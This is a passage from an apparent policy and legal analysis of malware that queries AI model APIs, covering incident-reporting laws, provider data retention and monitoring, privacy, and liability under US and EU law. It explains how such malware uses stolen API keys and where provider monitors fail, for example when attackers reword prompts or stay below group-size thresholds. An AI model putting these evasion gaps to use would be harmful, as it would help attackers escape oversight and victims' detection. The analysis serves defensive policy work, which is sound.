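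The RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's definitions. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but applies only to incidents that meet those definitions. Both laws were written mainly for disasters, and ordinary computer crime falls well below their thresholds.

The EU AI Act comes closest. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report "serious incidents", which are those that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If the stolen documents contained personal data, a lawyer could argue that the theft breached such rules. The act's voluntary code of practice is more specific. It mentions cyberattacks and gives providers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Google, Anthropic,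 OpenAI and Microsoft have all signed it.

The main dispute would be whether the model led to the breach. The provider could argue that the attackers got in through an email and could have written the commands themselves. A regulator could reply that the model wrote the commands that gathered the documents, and that indirect causes count. The regulator has the better argument if the malware could not have copied anything without the model's answer. It is also unclear whether a theft from 30 computers is serious enough to require a report, so a cautious provider would report it.

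NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to essential organisations and to many digital services. A central government ministry would probably have to report the break-in, unless it belonged to an exempt area such as national security or defence. It cannot report an attack it hasn't noticed, so a warning from the provider could start its 24-hour reporting period. The provider might count as a cloud service, but its own service was working normally, so it may not have to report the attack itself. The directive also lets organisations report threats voluntarily.

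The American law on critical infrastructure has the same limitation. It requires organisations in areas such as energy and health to report serious incidents they suffer, though CISA postponed the final version of the detailed reporting rule to 2026. The law does not cover a European ministry, and the provider has not suffered the incident. If the malware infected an American power company instead, the power company would have the duty to report.

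The real PROMPTSTEAL case would fit these AI laws even less well. Hugging Face served the model but had not trained it, and all three laws place their reporting duties mainly on developers. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was also too small. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. With about 32.5 billion parameters and 23.5 trillion tokens, that comes to about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations. The EU presumes a model is in its most capable category above 10²⁵ operations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶.

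### A duty to report suspected crime

Since these laws mostly don't cover the PROMPTSTEAL case, a legislature could require providers to report malware. The EU has a limited duty of this kind under the Digital Services Act. Companies that host other people's content must tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Stealing documents would rarely qualify, though an attack on a hospital might. It is also unclear whether answering prompts through an API counts as hosting.

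The best argument for a broader duty is that victims may have no other way to learn they were attacked. A provider that finds malware in a ministry and closes the attacker's account without telling the ministry has protected itself, but the malware may still be sending documents to the attacker. Voluntary reporting "where appropriate" lets the provider decide when to report, and it may prefer not to disclose that criminals used its model. A legal duty would also apply to its competitors, so no company would look worse than the others for reporting honestly. The law could also protect providers from lawsuits over good-faith reports, as it does for banks.

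The main argument against a legal duty to report suspicions is that most suspicions are wrong. If the law required a report for every key that the first check flagged in the earlier invented example, the authorities would receive about 55 false reports for every true one, many with details of honest customers' activity. A provider that feared a fine would report all of them, because a needless report would cost it less than a missed one.

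American law on child sexual abuse material shows that this concern is realistic. Online services must report such material when they become aware of it, and the national clearing house received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Researchers at Stanford University found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports were most urgent. The duty is still worth having because the crime is extremely serious and the material is often easy to recognise, whereas a request for Windows commands is much harder to interpret.

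The same law does not require companies to search for the material. If the government forced them to search, American courts could treat them as acting for the government and might exclude evidence they found without a warrant. A duty to report malware would raise the same problem if it also required providers to monitor customers. Without a monitoring requirement, a provider could avoid having to report malware by not looking for it.

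Reports can also endanger people when the provider operates in many countries. A government might call a dissident's privacy software malware and demand the account holder's name. Requiring providers to report to their own national cyber agency would be safer than requiring them to report to the police of any country where a request originated, although the agency would then have to decide which foreign governments to trust.

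No bill from 2026 clearly solves this. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill described earlier, would require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours. Because the duty would apply to developers, it might not cover a company like Hugging Face. Whether it helped against malware would also depend on whether "incident" included a customer's crime.

A narrow duty would avoid most of these problems. It could apply only once someone at the provider had confirmed that requests came from malware, for instance by matching them to a captured sample and ruling out security researchers. The provider would then have 72 hours to send its national cyber agency the name of the malware, the times of the requests and the IP addresses of the infected machines. It would also have to warn the owner of any stolen API key, and it would disclose the account holder's identity only through the usual legal process.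 In the PROMPTSTEAL case, this duty would have required Hugging Face to send a short list of addresses and times, which the agency could have used to find the infected computers.

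## Monitoring customers without exposing them

To tell a ministry which of its computers contacted a model, a provider must have kept the addresses and times of the requests. Many other checks on malware also depend on stored records, nearly all of which belong to honest customers. Logs that contain a few requests from malware may also contain patients' notes, draft contracts and unreleased code. Raz and colleagues cite Cyberhaven, a data-security company, which classified 34.8% of the data that workers submitted to AI tools as sensitive.

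### What providers keep, and for how long

The text of requests and replies shows what a customer asked for. Metadata, the information about a request other than its text, shows when the request arrived, which IP address it came from and which API key it used. Payment records and identity documents connect the account to a person or company.

Some customers' contracts include zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and replies. The provider can still keep metadata and account records. The main providers' policies on storing text differ considerably.

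| Service | Requests and replies kept | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it; nothing for approved customers |
| Anthropic's API, most models | Up to 30 days | Flagged text up to 2 years; nothing for approved customers, unless needed for the law or to combat misuse |
| Anthropic's most capable models | At least 30 days | Temporary exemption for some business customers |
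| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | – |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Nothing by default for customers with a master agreement |
| Microsoft Foundry | A sample of flagged text; no period given | Nothing for customers approved for modified monitoring |
| Hugging Face, when it routes requests to other hosts | Nothing | – |

These retention periods can change. In 2025 Google told Google Cloud customers that it would keep flagged prompts for up to 30 days. The limit is now 90 days.

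Providers often keep flagged text the longest. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a limit of two years for text that its classifiers flag as a violation, and seven years for the classifiers' scores. In the earlier invented example, over 98% of the keys the first check flagged belonged to innocent customers. If a provider kept all the flagged text for two years, it would keep these customers' text about 24 times as long as everyone else's. Security researchers would probably be overrepresented among these innocent customers.

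The companies restrict which of their employees can read this text. Microsoft lets authorised employees look up flagged requests one at a time, on secured computers and with a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees must also be located in the area. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can read retained conversations through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

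Zero data retention has exceptions as well. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers who have zero retention. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, after notifying the customer in writing. It can then keep text that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. It also keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, whatever the contract says.

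Anthropic went further on 9 June 2026, when it began requiring 30-day data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Customers with zero data retention had to give it up to use them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and describes a temporary exemption for eligible companies' internal use.

### Why thirty days can matter

Suppose malware infects two computers a day for thirty days, and each computer sends the same stored prompt once. Each day the provider receives two identical requests, which is not unusual. Over the month it receives sixty, from sixty addresses, all with the same API key. If the provider deletes all requests every night, it never has more than two of them to compare.

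Stored text also helps when researchers discover malware late. If they publish its prompt on the thirtieth day, a provider that has kept a month of prompts can find all sixty addresses. Without stored prompts, it can only wait for the next request. Under Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* policy, the company does not store the text of requests it routes or the replies, and its debugging logs contain no user data. If it had the same policy in July 2025, it could not have searched old requests for PROMPTSTEAL's prompts, but it could have disabled the captured access tokens without those records.

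An attacker is unlikely to get approval for zero data retention. But one who steals an approved bank's API key can use the bank's account under its zero-retention terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that misuse of business customers' stolen credentials is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It also argues that checking each interaction and then discarding it is not enough to catch attacks spread over several sessions and accounts.

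Independent research supports comparing requests across accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found that a monitor that did this caught simulated attacks about 30% earlier than one that judged each session separately, though its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. This shows that the monitor needs some memory of earlier requests, but not that it needs a month of their full text.

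### Keeping less than the full text

A provider can replace each prompt with its hash, a short code like those used to identify files, and count repeated prompts without keeping their text. But anyone with the codes can test guesses. If an employee suspects that a customer asked a particular question about an illness, he can hash the question and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents outsiders who steal the codes from doing this, but the provider still can because it has the key.

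Hashes of whole prompts also fail to match requests like PROMPTSPY's, which differ in part each time. Shingles, which are short, overlapping runs of words or characters, can solve this problem. A program can hash each shingle and count how many two texts share. Two PROMPTSPY requests would share the shingles from their fixed instructions. Google says it may create "anonymized shingles" from the logs of one model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), but does not explain how. It also keeps the full logs for up to 30 days.

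A provider can match reworded prompts by keeping their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the prompts' meaning. But in 2023, researchers at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of short texts exactly from their embeddings, so a provider should protect embeddings almost as carefully as the prompts.

Some hosts keep only metadata. DeepInfra, which runs open-weight models, generally logs details such as a request's cost and settings but not its content. A provider can also scan requests as they arrive and store nothing. The probe from Alfano and colleagues could work this way.

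The table below assumes that the first three methods also keep the time, key and network address of each request.

| Task | Full logs | Hashed shingles | Embeddings | Metadata only | Scanning without storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a prompt repeated over weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notice the same request in new words | Yes | Rarely | Usually | No | No |
| Notice new addresses, fixed intervals or a jump in volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
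| Block a known malware prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Find newly discovered malware in last month's traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by key or address | No |
| Let a person check an old alarm | Yes | No | No | No | No |

When malware uses a stored prompt, hashed shingles and metadata preserve most of what a provider needs. The provider could keep these for every customer for thirty days, and keep full text only after an alarm. A reviewer could not read earlier requests and would have to wait for the account to send another, which is a real drawback if the malware sends only two requests from each machine. Shingles would also fail against an attacker who writes a new prompt each time, as NIK C2's operators can.

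Microsoft warns customers that without human review, detection of abuse "may be less accurate". Software can still flag an account, but nobody at Microsoft can read the stored prompts to check whether it was wrong.

### Whether anonymous summaries can find an attacker

Providers can also study how people use a model without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built for this purpose. A model first summarises each conversation's topic, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar topics and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and another check removes any that still contain private information before analysts see them.

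Clio is good at describing what people do in general. It put 94% of nearly 20,000 invented conversations in the right category, and processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. When Anthropic checked its results for 5,000 real conversations, it found no private information in the final groups. Tamkin and colleagues concede that they cannot mathematically guarantee privacy, because the summaries are free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like these.

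Clio is poor at finding a single offender because it discards small groups. Malware with one hard-coded key might run on 10,000 computers, but the provider would see only one account, so Clio would discard the group if no other account sent similar requests. Clio would be more useful if the malware used a hundred stolen keys, since a hundred accounts sending the same odd request might form a group large enough to keep.

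Anthropic has used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that were producing spam. To ban them, it must have had some way to trace the group back to individual accounts. An analyst who can do that can identify customers, so the system's privacy depends on who may do so and for what reason. The usage figures that Tamkin and colleagues published also leave out API customers, whose accounts LLM-querying malware uses.

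### Leaving the records with the customer

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced ways to monitor stored text without letting their own staff read it. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic described its protections as equivalent to zero data retention. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a business can keep the records in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software analyses a moving window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer's staff, who investigate them.

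OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to restrict the account.

Both systems should help when someone steals a company's API key, because the company's staff would see the alert and could recognise requests that weren't theirs. They are less useful if the customer is dishonest, or if the employee who reads the alerts is the one misusing the model. OpenAI's version has an advantage in these cases because OpenAI at least learns that something serious has happened.

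It is less clear whether either system could find malware that uses twenty keys from twenty companies. Each company's storage would contain only part of the pattern, and neither announcement explains whether the software can compare records across customers. Sharing hashes of short, overlapping pieces of text between customers might be enough to find the malware, but the customers would have to agree to it.

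*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a promise to keep employees from reading data does not keep the company's software from reading it. The software has to decrypt the text to analyse it, wherever the text is stored. The article also notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Customers therefore have to trust the companies' descriptions of what the software sends back.

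### When the records contain stolen files

Malware can send a provider the private data of people who have never used its service, though the debate over monitoring is mostly about customers' privacy. PROMPTSPY sends Gemini the text on a victim's screen, which could include a bank balance or a message from a doctor. An attacker using NIK C2 can ask a model to analyse files taken from an infected computer. The provider may then hold stolen personal data for weeks without knowing it.

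Such data may be the only evidence of what the attacker took, and it may show who needs a warning. Deleting it as soon as the provider discovers it, however respectful, could destroy that information. Keeping everything indefinitely would create a second place from which someone could steal it. A sensible middle course would be to move the relevant requests to separate encrypted storage, remove them from ordinary logs, and set a date for deletion. Police who need the data kept longer can ask the provider. US law already lets the authorities require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a court order.

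The provider should inspect only enough to confirm the attack and identify the victims. If a stolen document has a ministry's name at the top, the reviewer rarely needs to read the rest. Software can search for email addresses or organisation names and show the reviewer only those. The markers that Raz and colleagues propose would be better, because a match identifies the owner without anyone reading the document.

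When returning the files, the provider should not simply give them to the account holder, who may be the attacker or, even if innocent, may have no right to them. If a thief used a dentist's key to analyse a ministry's documents, the dentist could reasonably ask what had happened on his account, but sending him the full logs would give him the ministry's documents. He needs the times, the number of requests, the addresses and the cost. The provider should confirm that it is dealing with the ministry before sending it a list of the files, and copies if the ministry no longer has its own.

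Customer-held storage makes this problem worse. If the dentist's logs went to his own cloud account, the stolen documents would go there too, and the provider might have no copy. The dentist could then delete them before anyone warned the ministry. Contracts for such systems should specify what customers should do if an alert reveals other people's data, including whom to contact and how long to preserve it.

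Under zero data retention, a provider keeps no stolen files after a request is finished, but it also cannot tell victims what the attacker sent. Metadata can still show that a particular computer contacted the model, which is usually enough to start an investigation of that computer.

### What US law allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American law on disclosing stored messages. It gives companies more freedom to read what is on their own systems than to disclose it to others. The act protects data held by electronic communication services, which let users exchange messages, and by remote computing services, which store or process data for the public.

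Lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act protects prompts sent to model APIs. An API that receives text and returns an answer looks like a processing service. But the Act protects text held by such a service only if the provider's permitted access is limited to storage and processing, so a contract that allows wider use might remove that protection. A provider could also argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt, unlike an email company that delivers a message to someone else, and intended recipients may disclose what they receive.

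In 2024, a California appeals court held that the Stored Communications Act did not stop Snap and Meta from disclosing users' messages, because the companies could access them for their own business purposes. The state's supreme court then agreed to review the case. Neither company was selling access to a model, so even a final ruling would not settle whether the Act stops API providers from disclosing their customers' messages.

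If the Act does apply, its exceptions fit malware awkwardly:

- **Protecting the service.** A provider may disclose text when this is necessary to protect its own rights or property. That could cover an investigation of fraud against the provider, but it is a weaker basis for helping a victim whose documents an attacker has copied.
- **Emergencies.** A provider may disclose text to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. Malware in a hospital's intensive care unit would qualify. Theft of ordinary office documents would not.
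- **Evidence of a crime.** A provider may give police text that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. A provider that found the text by searching for malware may have trouble calling the discovery inadvertent.

The rules for metadata are looser. A provider may generally give it to anyone except a government body, and the Act counts only American bodies as governmental. An American provider could therefore send a list of infected addresses to a Ukrainian ministry under this rule, but it would need an exception, a court order or another law to send the same list to an American agency. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act can authorize some disclosures to American agencies while it remains in force. Foreign privacy laws may still apply.

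This uncertainty is a good reason for the provider to warn victims with addresses and times first, since sharing those carries less legal risk than sharing text. It can store the text securely until someone with a court order or the victim's consent asks for it.

### What EU law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation governs most personal data, including data in prompts and, in many cases, network addresses. A provider needs a legal basis for monitoring, most likely legitimate interest. This basis requires a genuine purpose, processing that is necessary for that purpose, and a fair balance against the rights of the people concerned. The regulation's preamble gives network security and fraud prevention as examples of legitimate interests, so stopping malware should easily count as a genuine purpose.

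Necessity is harder to establish. Data minimisation limits a company to the data its purpose requires, and a related rule limits how long it may keep that data. If hashed shingles would detect a repeated prompt, a provider needs a further reason to keep everyone's full text. It might need the text to catch attackers who change their wording, for example, but it should be able to support that with evidence.

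The providers' policies offer little such evidence. The companies keep text for 30, 55 or 90 days for broadly the same purpose, and none publishes how many attacks it would miss with a shorter period. A provider could measure this by checking how many confirmed cases it would have found with only a week's data. If it would have found 95% of them, it would have difficulty justifying keeping text for three months.

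A hospital that sends patient records to a model usually decides why and how the data is used, and the provider acts on the hospital's instructions. When the provider searches the same text for malware, it may be acting for its own purposes, which would make it directly responsible to the patients. The hospital and the provider need to account for this in their contracts and privacy notices.

The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing one prompt probably doesn't qualify, but closing a freelance developer's account could cost her a month's income. If the provider justifies such a decision as necessary for its contract with her, it must let her get human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A large company has no equivalent right because the rule protects only individuals.

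Having an employee approve every ban may not solve this. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who approves hundreds of bans an hour based on a risk score adds little protection. The reviewer needs enough time and information to recognize when the score is wrong.

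### The risk from identity checks

Identity checks create more data that criminals would like to steal. This data is harder to replace than a leaked API key, which a company can change in minutes. Replacing a passport takes time and money, and a customer cannot replace her face at all. The verification company also holds some of this data, so customers depend on the security of a business they may never have heard of.

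Leaks at suppliers have already affected AI customers. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied data from Mixpanel, a web analytics provider it used. The data included the names and email addresses of some API customers, but no prompts, API keys or identity documents. In a more serious case in October 2025, the chat service Discord said that an attacker who compromised a customer-service contractor may have seen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Discord had collected them to handle appeals over users' ages.

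Discord's case shows the risk in appeals as well as in identity checks. A company may delete documents promptly after a routine check but send copies to another contractor when a customer disputes the result. In a safer system, the verification company would confirm the customer's identity and delete the images within days. The provider could keep the verified name in case police request it later, and a keyed hash of the document number to stop one passport from verifying many accounts. It would not need the passport image for either purpose.

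### The case against watching everyone

The civil-liberties objection to monitoring is that it exposes millions of people to scrutiny in order to find a few attackers. People tell models about their health, debts and politics, and businesses send them secrets. A system built to search for malware can also search for criticism of a government or requests about abortion. Customers who know this may avoid legitimate subjects, and a government that could not build such a system may demand access to the provider's.

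Litigants have already sought stored customer text for purposes unrelated to malware. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including chats users had erased, because of a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times*. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it did not have their data.

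Professional duties can also make monitoring unacceptable. The Illinois ARDC, which registers and disciplines the state's lawyers, advises in a guide that systems without abuse-monitoring logs are generally more suitable for sensitive information. When Anthropic made data retention compulsory for Fable 5, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions.

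The providers reply that they limit access, delete most text automatically and do not train on business customers' data without permission. They also argue that monitoring benefits customers because it can reveal that someone has stolen their keys. These are fair points, and they justify some monitoring, but they don't settle how much. The best evidence for storing text across requests concerns skilled attackers who spread their work over many sessions. For a program like PROMPTSTEAL, which repeats a few stored prompts, a provider can do most of the monitoring with less intrusive records.

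Retention rules, like identity checks, are strictest for the most powerful models, which known malware has needed least. Reducing text retention for these models might therefore do little to weaken efforts against this kind of malware, though it could make other cyberattacks harder to detect.

### Checks on the provider

Notice is the simplest safeguard. Before customers sign up, the provider should tell them what data it keeps, for how long, and what would lead an employee to read it. If an employee does read a customer's text, the provider should normally tell the customer afterwards. It may need to delay notice while it investigates an attacker, but it should set a date for reconsidering the delay. It should tell the owner of a stolen key immediately, since the attacker is someone else.

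Appeals differ between providers. Google's *Abuse monitoring* says that the company will include an appeal link when it contacts a Gemini customer about a suspension or closure. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber terms give OpenAI sole discretion to suspend a customer's access to the programme, without a refund. With Private Safety Processing, a customer who wants to contest an alert can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text. An innocent customer may therefore have to give up some of the privacy that the system protects to clear her name. She could give up less if OpenAI told her which request caused the alert, so that she could show only that one.

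A useful appeal would go to someone who did not make the original decision and who has the power to restore the account. Two days is a long wait for a business that depends on the model. In the meantime, the provider could let the business keep using the model with a low spending limit and the suspicious type of request blocked, unless there was clear evidence that the account was controlling malware.

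Access logs can deter employees from reading customers' text out of curiosity, but only if somebody checks them. Anthropic offers eligible organisations logs that show when its staff have accessed their data. Smaller customers could receive a simpler version, such as an email stating the date and reason for each access.

Outside auditors could take a random sample of 200 occasions on which staff read customers' text and check whether each had a flag or another valid reason. To test deletion, they could send prompts that contain unique phrases and search the provider's systems for those phrases after the promised deletion date. They could also submit harmless security work to measure how often it leads to human review, and publish that rate without revealing the detection rules or any customer's text.

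## Whether a provider is liable, and how far the comparison with web hosts holds

No court is known to have ruled on whether a model provider is liable for an attack by malware that queried its model, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other services, especially web hosts, which store pages, videos and posts that other people supply. The United States and the European Union protect hosts from some liability for what their users do. Whether a model provider needs similar protection depends partly on who brings the case, because a prosecutor, a victim and a customer would each have to prove something different.

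### Three kinds of case

| Who brings the case | Likely claim | What the provider must have known or intended | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Aiding a computer crime | It knew of the crime and meant to help | Showing intent |
| Malware's victim | Aiding the attacker | It knowingly gave substantial help | Showing more than a failure to act |
| Malware's victim | Negligence | Nothing, but it should have foreseen the harm | Showing a duty to strangers, and a loss the law compensates |
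| Owner of a stolen key | Breach of contract | Nothing | Finding a promise the provider broke |

Criminal liability would be the hardest to prove. Under US federal law, someone who helps with a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it, but only if they intended the crime to succeed. Hugging Face's service supplied the commands that PROMPTSTEAL used to copy documents, but there is no sign that anyone at the company knew about the malware before July 2025, and they could not have intended to help with a crime they didn't know about.

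A company can't protect itself by avoiding proof of a crime it strongly suspects. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a defendant who believes a fact is highly probable, and deliberately avoids confirming it, can count as knowing it. An executive who told staff not to open a report about one customer's malware might meet that test, but a provider would not meet it just by knowing that some of its millions of customers are probably criminals.

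Florida is testing how far criminal liability extends to AI providers. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, after prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. His office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, cites a state law under which anyone who aids or counsels a crime may be treated as a principal offender. It quotes Uthmeier as saying that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to show a guilty mind within OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors have subpoenaed the company's policies on threats and on reporting crimes, and OpenAI denies responsibility.

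The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue hackers but rules out claims for negligently designed software. A malware victim seeking money from the provider would therefore probably sue under general tort law, the law of civil wrongs, arguing that the provider knowingly helped the attacker or was careless. Carelessness is the more promising claim if the provider didn't notice the attack.

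The owner of a stolen key has a contract with the provider, and the provider can break it without knowing. The owner might have a good claim if the provider had promised to stop at a spending cap and then charged more. A policy that forbids customers to run malware is unlikely to support a claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, the plaintiffs treated Meta's rules against scams as a promise to keep scams out. The law professor Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the court disagreed, because the rules bound users and described Meta's own efforts only as aspirations.

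### Helping a crime through a general service

The leading US case on companies whose general services help wrongdoers is the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of ISIS. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an antiterrorism law that allows suits against anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but still recommended ISIS posts and removed too few of them.

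All nine justices rejected the claim. They held that aiding a wrong means consciously and culpably taking part in it to help it succeed. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so a plaintiff with little evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family did not allege that the gunman had planned the attack on their platforms. At most, the companies had failed to act, and the family could not identify any duty for communication services to cut off customers who use them for crime. The opinion, as quoted by the Free Speech Center, compares the companies with phone companies, which don't aid a drug deal just because the dealers used their phones.

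The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises the justices for treating recommendation algorithms as passive. A model that writes new text is even harder to describe as passive.

To judge whether help was substantial, the U.S. Supreme Court used six factors from *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who kept the accounts for a burglar. They give mixed results for PROMPTSTEAL:

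- **The act.** The malware stole government documents, which is serious but far less so than a massacre.
- **The amount of help.** The model supplied only a few lines of commands, but the malware could not copy the documents without them.
- **Presence.** The provider's computers answered while the theft was under way. The social networks had no such part in the shooting.
- **Relationship.** The attacker was at most an ordinary customer, and probably a thief using other customers' tokens.
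- **State of mind.** The provider apparently knew nothing.
- **Duration.** Each exchange took seconds, though the campaign may have lasted weeks.

The provider was closer to the wrongdoing than Twitter was, but it would probably win because it didn't know about the malware. If it had known and kept answering, the outcome would be much less certain. It could still cite *Taamneh*, because the justices refused to make communication companies liable merely for knowing about wrongdoers and failing to stop them. The victim could reply that the provider did more than fail to stop the attacker, because it wrote his next command.

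The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed liability further in a copyright case, *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Record companies had sued Cox, an internet service provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, they had sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to share music illegally. They pointed out that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for this, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

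The justices reversed the verdict. Seven of them held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. Law professor Tyler Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the ruling seems to reject a standard that appeals courts had used for over 50 years, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it were enough.

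If courts applied the same rule to malware, mainstream providers would almost always win, because they forbid malware and their models have many lawful uses. A relay that advertised stolen access to criminals could still lose, because it would be encouraging the crime. But *Cox* is a copyright case, and state courts decide for themselves what counts as aiding a theft of documents.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win, but her reasoning would give model providers less protection. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, and would let courts infer intent when someone knows that harm is substantially certain to result. Her example is a person who hands over a gun knowing that the recipient will shoot someone. Cox did not know enough for a court to infer intent, because it could see which connection had been used to infringe but not who in the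 household, hospital or university was responsible.

A model provider can know more than Cox did. If an attacker opened an account only to run malware, nearly every request made with that account's key helps to rob someone. Even if the attacker stole the key from a dentist, the provider can tell the malware's prompts from those of the dentist's booking system. A provider that had confirmed which requests came from the malware and kept answering them would be close to the position of the person with the gun. When the requests come through a relay with 5,000 users, the provider's position is more like Cox's.

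### Section 230 and text that the service writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars US courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Meta. The protection generally applies even if the service knew about the post. It does not block federal criminal prosecutions.

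The words "someone else" create the difficulty for model providers. Under the statutory definition quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as its provider. The model wrote PROMPTSTEAL's commands in response to a request written by the malware's developers.

Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230 (and has no connection with the Cox of the copyright case), agrees that it does not cover generated text, Reason reports. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, reached the same conclusion about false statements by chatbots in *Large Libel Models?* (2023). Jess Miers, also a law professor, argued the opposite in 2023, on the grounds that a model responds to what its user asks and draws on text other people wrote, much as a search engine does when it completes a query or summarises a page.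 She also warned that lawsuits over users' prompts would be hardest on small companies.

Cistulli (2026), in an article on generative AI, discusses two tests that courts have used in older cases. The first is whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and the second is whether it only supplied a neutral tool that the user misused. Under both tests, a provider has a better argument about malware than about libel. When a chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, the unlawful part is the chatbot's own sentence. A command that copies files is lawful until the attacker runs it on someone else's computer.

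It is unclear whether that argument would work, because the closest ruling favours victims. In *Bouck*, scammers had allegedly used Meta's AI advertising tool to turn their ideas into finished advertisements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He reasoned that the wording was Meta's creation, even though the tool would not have produced it without the scammers' input. On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. A provider whose model writes commands for malware looks more like Meta in *Bouck* than in *Suddeth*.

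The plaintiffs in *Bouck* lost anyway. Goldman explains that because they had blamed Meta for false statements about shares, Meta could argue that this was a securities case, which a federal law barred them from bringing under state law. The judge agreed in June. As a result, no appeals court reviewed his view of Section 230, which does not bind other judges.

Other rulings are divided. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X*, in which the same federal district court held in 2024 that a platform kept its protection when it used AI to moderate content. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds judges increasingly reluctant to dismiss generative-AI cases early under Section 230. Some companies may doubt the defence. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the chatbot company Character.AI had not raised this defence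 when a mother sued over her son's suicide. The Fortune article also describes a 2023 Senate bill that would have removed any Section 230 protection for generative AI.

Section 230 would give OpenAI a much stronger defence in the SesameOp case, because the attackers wrote the encrypted orders and OpenAI only stored them, as a web host would. A relay might also have a good defence, since it passes on text written by another company's model.

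### Copyright notices as a pattern

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 law, gives hosts a safe harbour on certain conditions. A host must not know that particular material infringes copyright. It must remove the material quickly when it finds out or receives a proper notice, and close repeat infringers' accounts where appropriate. It does not have to search for infringement. If the user sends a counter-notice, the host normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

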